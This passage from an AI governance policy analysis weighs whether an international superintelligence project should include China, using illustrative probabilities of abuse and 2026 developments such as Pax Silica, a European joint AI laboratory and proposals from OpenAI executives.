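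Some governments want to belong to both groups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. One of them, Kazakhstan, also joined the Chinese organisation. Neither group asks its members to give up their own AI programmes, so belonging to both is much easier than it would be if one of them were MacAskill's project.

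### Whether to include China from the start

A project without China would still have a competitor. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another actor would probably catch up within a couple of years. To have time to make its AI safe, an international project would therefore need China's cooperation first and other countries' soon afterwards.

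China might also build an alternative while excluded, as the Soviet Union did when it stayed out of Intelsat. The United States kept China out of the International Space Station, and China completed its own station in 2022.

The main objections to including China are that the project would leak secrets, move slowly and become deadlocked. Bostrom warns that staff from all over the world, perhaps with diplomatic protection, could steal code or models before anyone had made them safe. An American official would worry most about Chinese staff going home and using what they had learned to build a better model, and China would have the same worry about American staff.

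ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows how slowly rivals can build something together. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later. They now expect research to begin in 2034. Fusion is very difficult, so a single country might also have been late, but the members made the work harder by splitting the manufacture of parts among themselves. Such a long delay would be acceptable in an AI project only if nobody else were building superintelligence.

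MacAskill also fears deadlock in a UN-led project, where permanent members of the Security Council might block decisions. A veto would protect China, but the project might then be unable to respond to an emergency.

Including China could also frighten other countries. Suppose India sees a 0.2 chance that the United States would abuse a decisive advantage and a 0.6 chance that China would. In a coalition without China, the United States has a 0.3 chance of capturing the project. If China joined as an equal, the United States and China might each have a 0.15 chance of capturing it. China and India both add 0.05 for the risk that the body itself abuses its power.

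| | China's belief in abuse | India's belief in abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition without China | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.17 | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.11 |
| Coalition with China | 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.11 | 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.17 |

With these invented numbers, admitting China moves China below the 0.14 threshold and India above it. A project may therefore be unable to seem neutral to everyone, even if it treats all its members the same way.

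One compromise would be to give China a key to the data centres but no access to the weights. Bostrom's system would allow this, and the key would protect China better than shares would. But if China could stop the project alone, it could threaten to do so during a crisis over Taiwan, so the United States would probably reject the arrangement. If China needed several American allies to agree, it would have little reason to trust the key to protect it. Adding key-holders such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa might help, provided neither Washington nor Beijing could expect to control their decisions.

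The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would avoid some of these difficulties because the United States and China would not have to share a model. Each would use its own inspectors and intelligence services to check the other's compliance. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored site, and the agreement would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

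This would reassure China about the United States but might worry everyone else. India would not have a seat on the council at first, and the council's members could disrupt an Indian project that broke the rules. India might still be safer with a ban enforced mainly by the two strongest AI powers than with either of them building superintelligence. But if the halt broke down, those two countries would be best placed to start again.

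### Whether states would let a neutral body dominate them

There is no direct evidence that rivals would accept an international AI project. No international body has ever had a decisive advantage over its members, and no government has offered to give up its frontier AI to one. Bostrom thinks it conceivable that countries would close their own projects more readily for an international laboratory than for an American company, but this is a guess, and he describes a joint project that replaced American and Chinese efforts as a remote prospect.

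The best recent evidence of what governments want is a September 2026 statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they called for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached certain capabilities. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

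These governments asked for a body that could supervise other people's AI, which is much easier to accept than one that would own superintelligence. Five of the six absent countries have nuclear weapons, so most of the states best able to resist such a body were missing. Tanner and colleagues report that at the UN's AI dialogue in July, governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other participants ranked safety first. Many states seem to want more AI of their own, so they may not willingly leave it to someone else.

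On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint AI laboratory with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers and will start with just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is about a thirty-fifth of what the Centre for Future Generations thinks a CERN for AI would need. Neighbours with close political ties founded the laboratory, so it is weak evidence of whether rivals would cooperate. Germany and the Netherlands, which would be founders of MacAskill's project, have now chosen to fund an alternative to American AI.

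OpenAI has proposed less neutral international bodies. In May 2026 one of its executives, Chris Lehane, supported a global body that the United States would lead and China could join, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that followed its rules, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A rival would notice that the United States might be able to cut off its access to the technology.

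There is even less evidence about China. In an opinion article in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, a fellow at a Chinese think tank praised CERN for making decisions by consensus and rotating its leadership. The fellow thought Chinese officials had probably considered CERN when they proposed their own organisation, but offered no evidence. Wang Yi's invitation to all countries shows that China wants them to join a body it sponsors, but not that China would submit to one it did not control.

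The Soviet Union joined the IAEA, but the agency never had the power to dominate it. Cooperation on fusion also involved little military risk. The belief that a nuclear power would accept a superintelligent body able to overrule it is therefore almost entirely conjecture.

Nobody has yet written a plan that deals with all these problems. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of detail, particularly about how it would serve the interests of companies and governments. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions most useful for safety, such as a pause and a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. It recommends agreeing on red lines first and then creating a body like the IAEA to check compliance. Governments could try this without giving anyone control of superintelligence, and they would learn whether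 the United States and China were willing to obey an international inspector.
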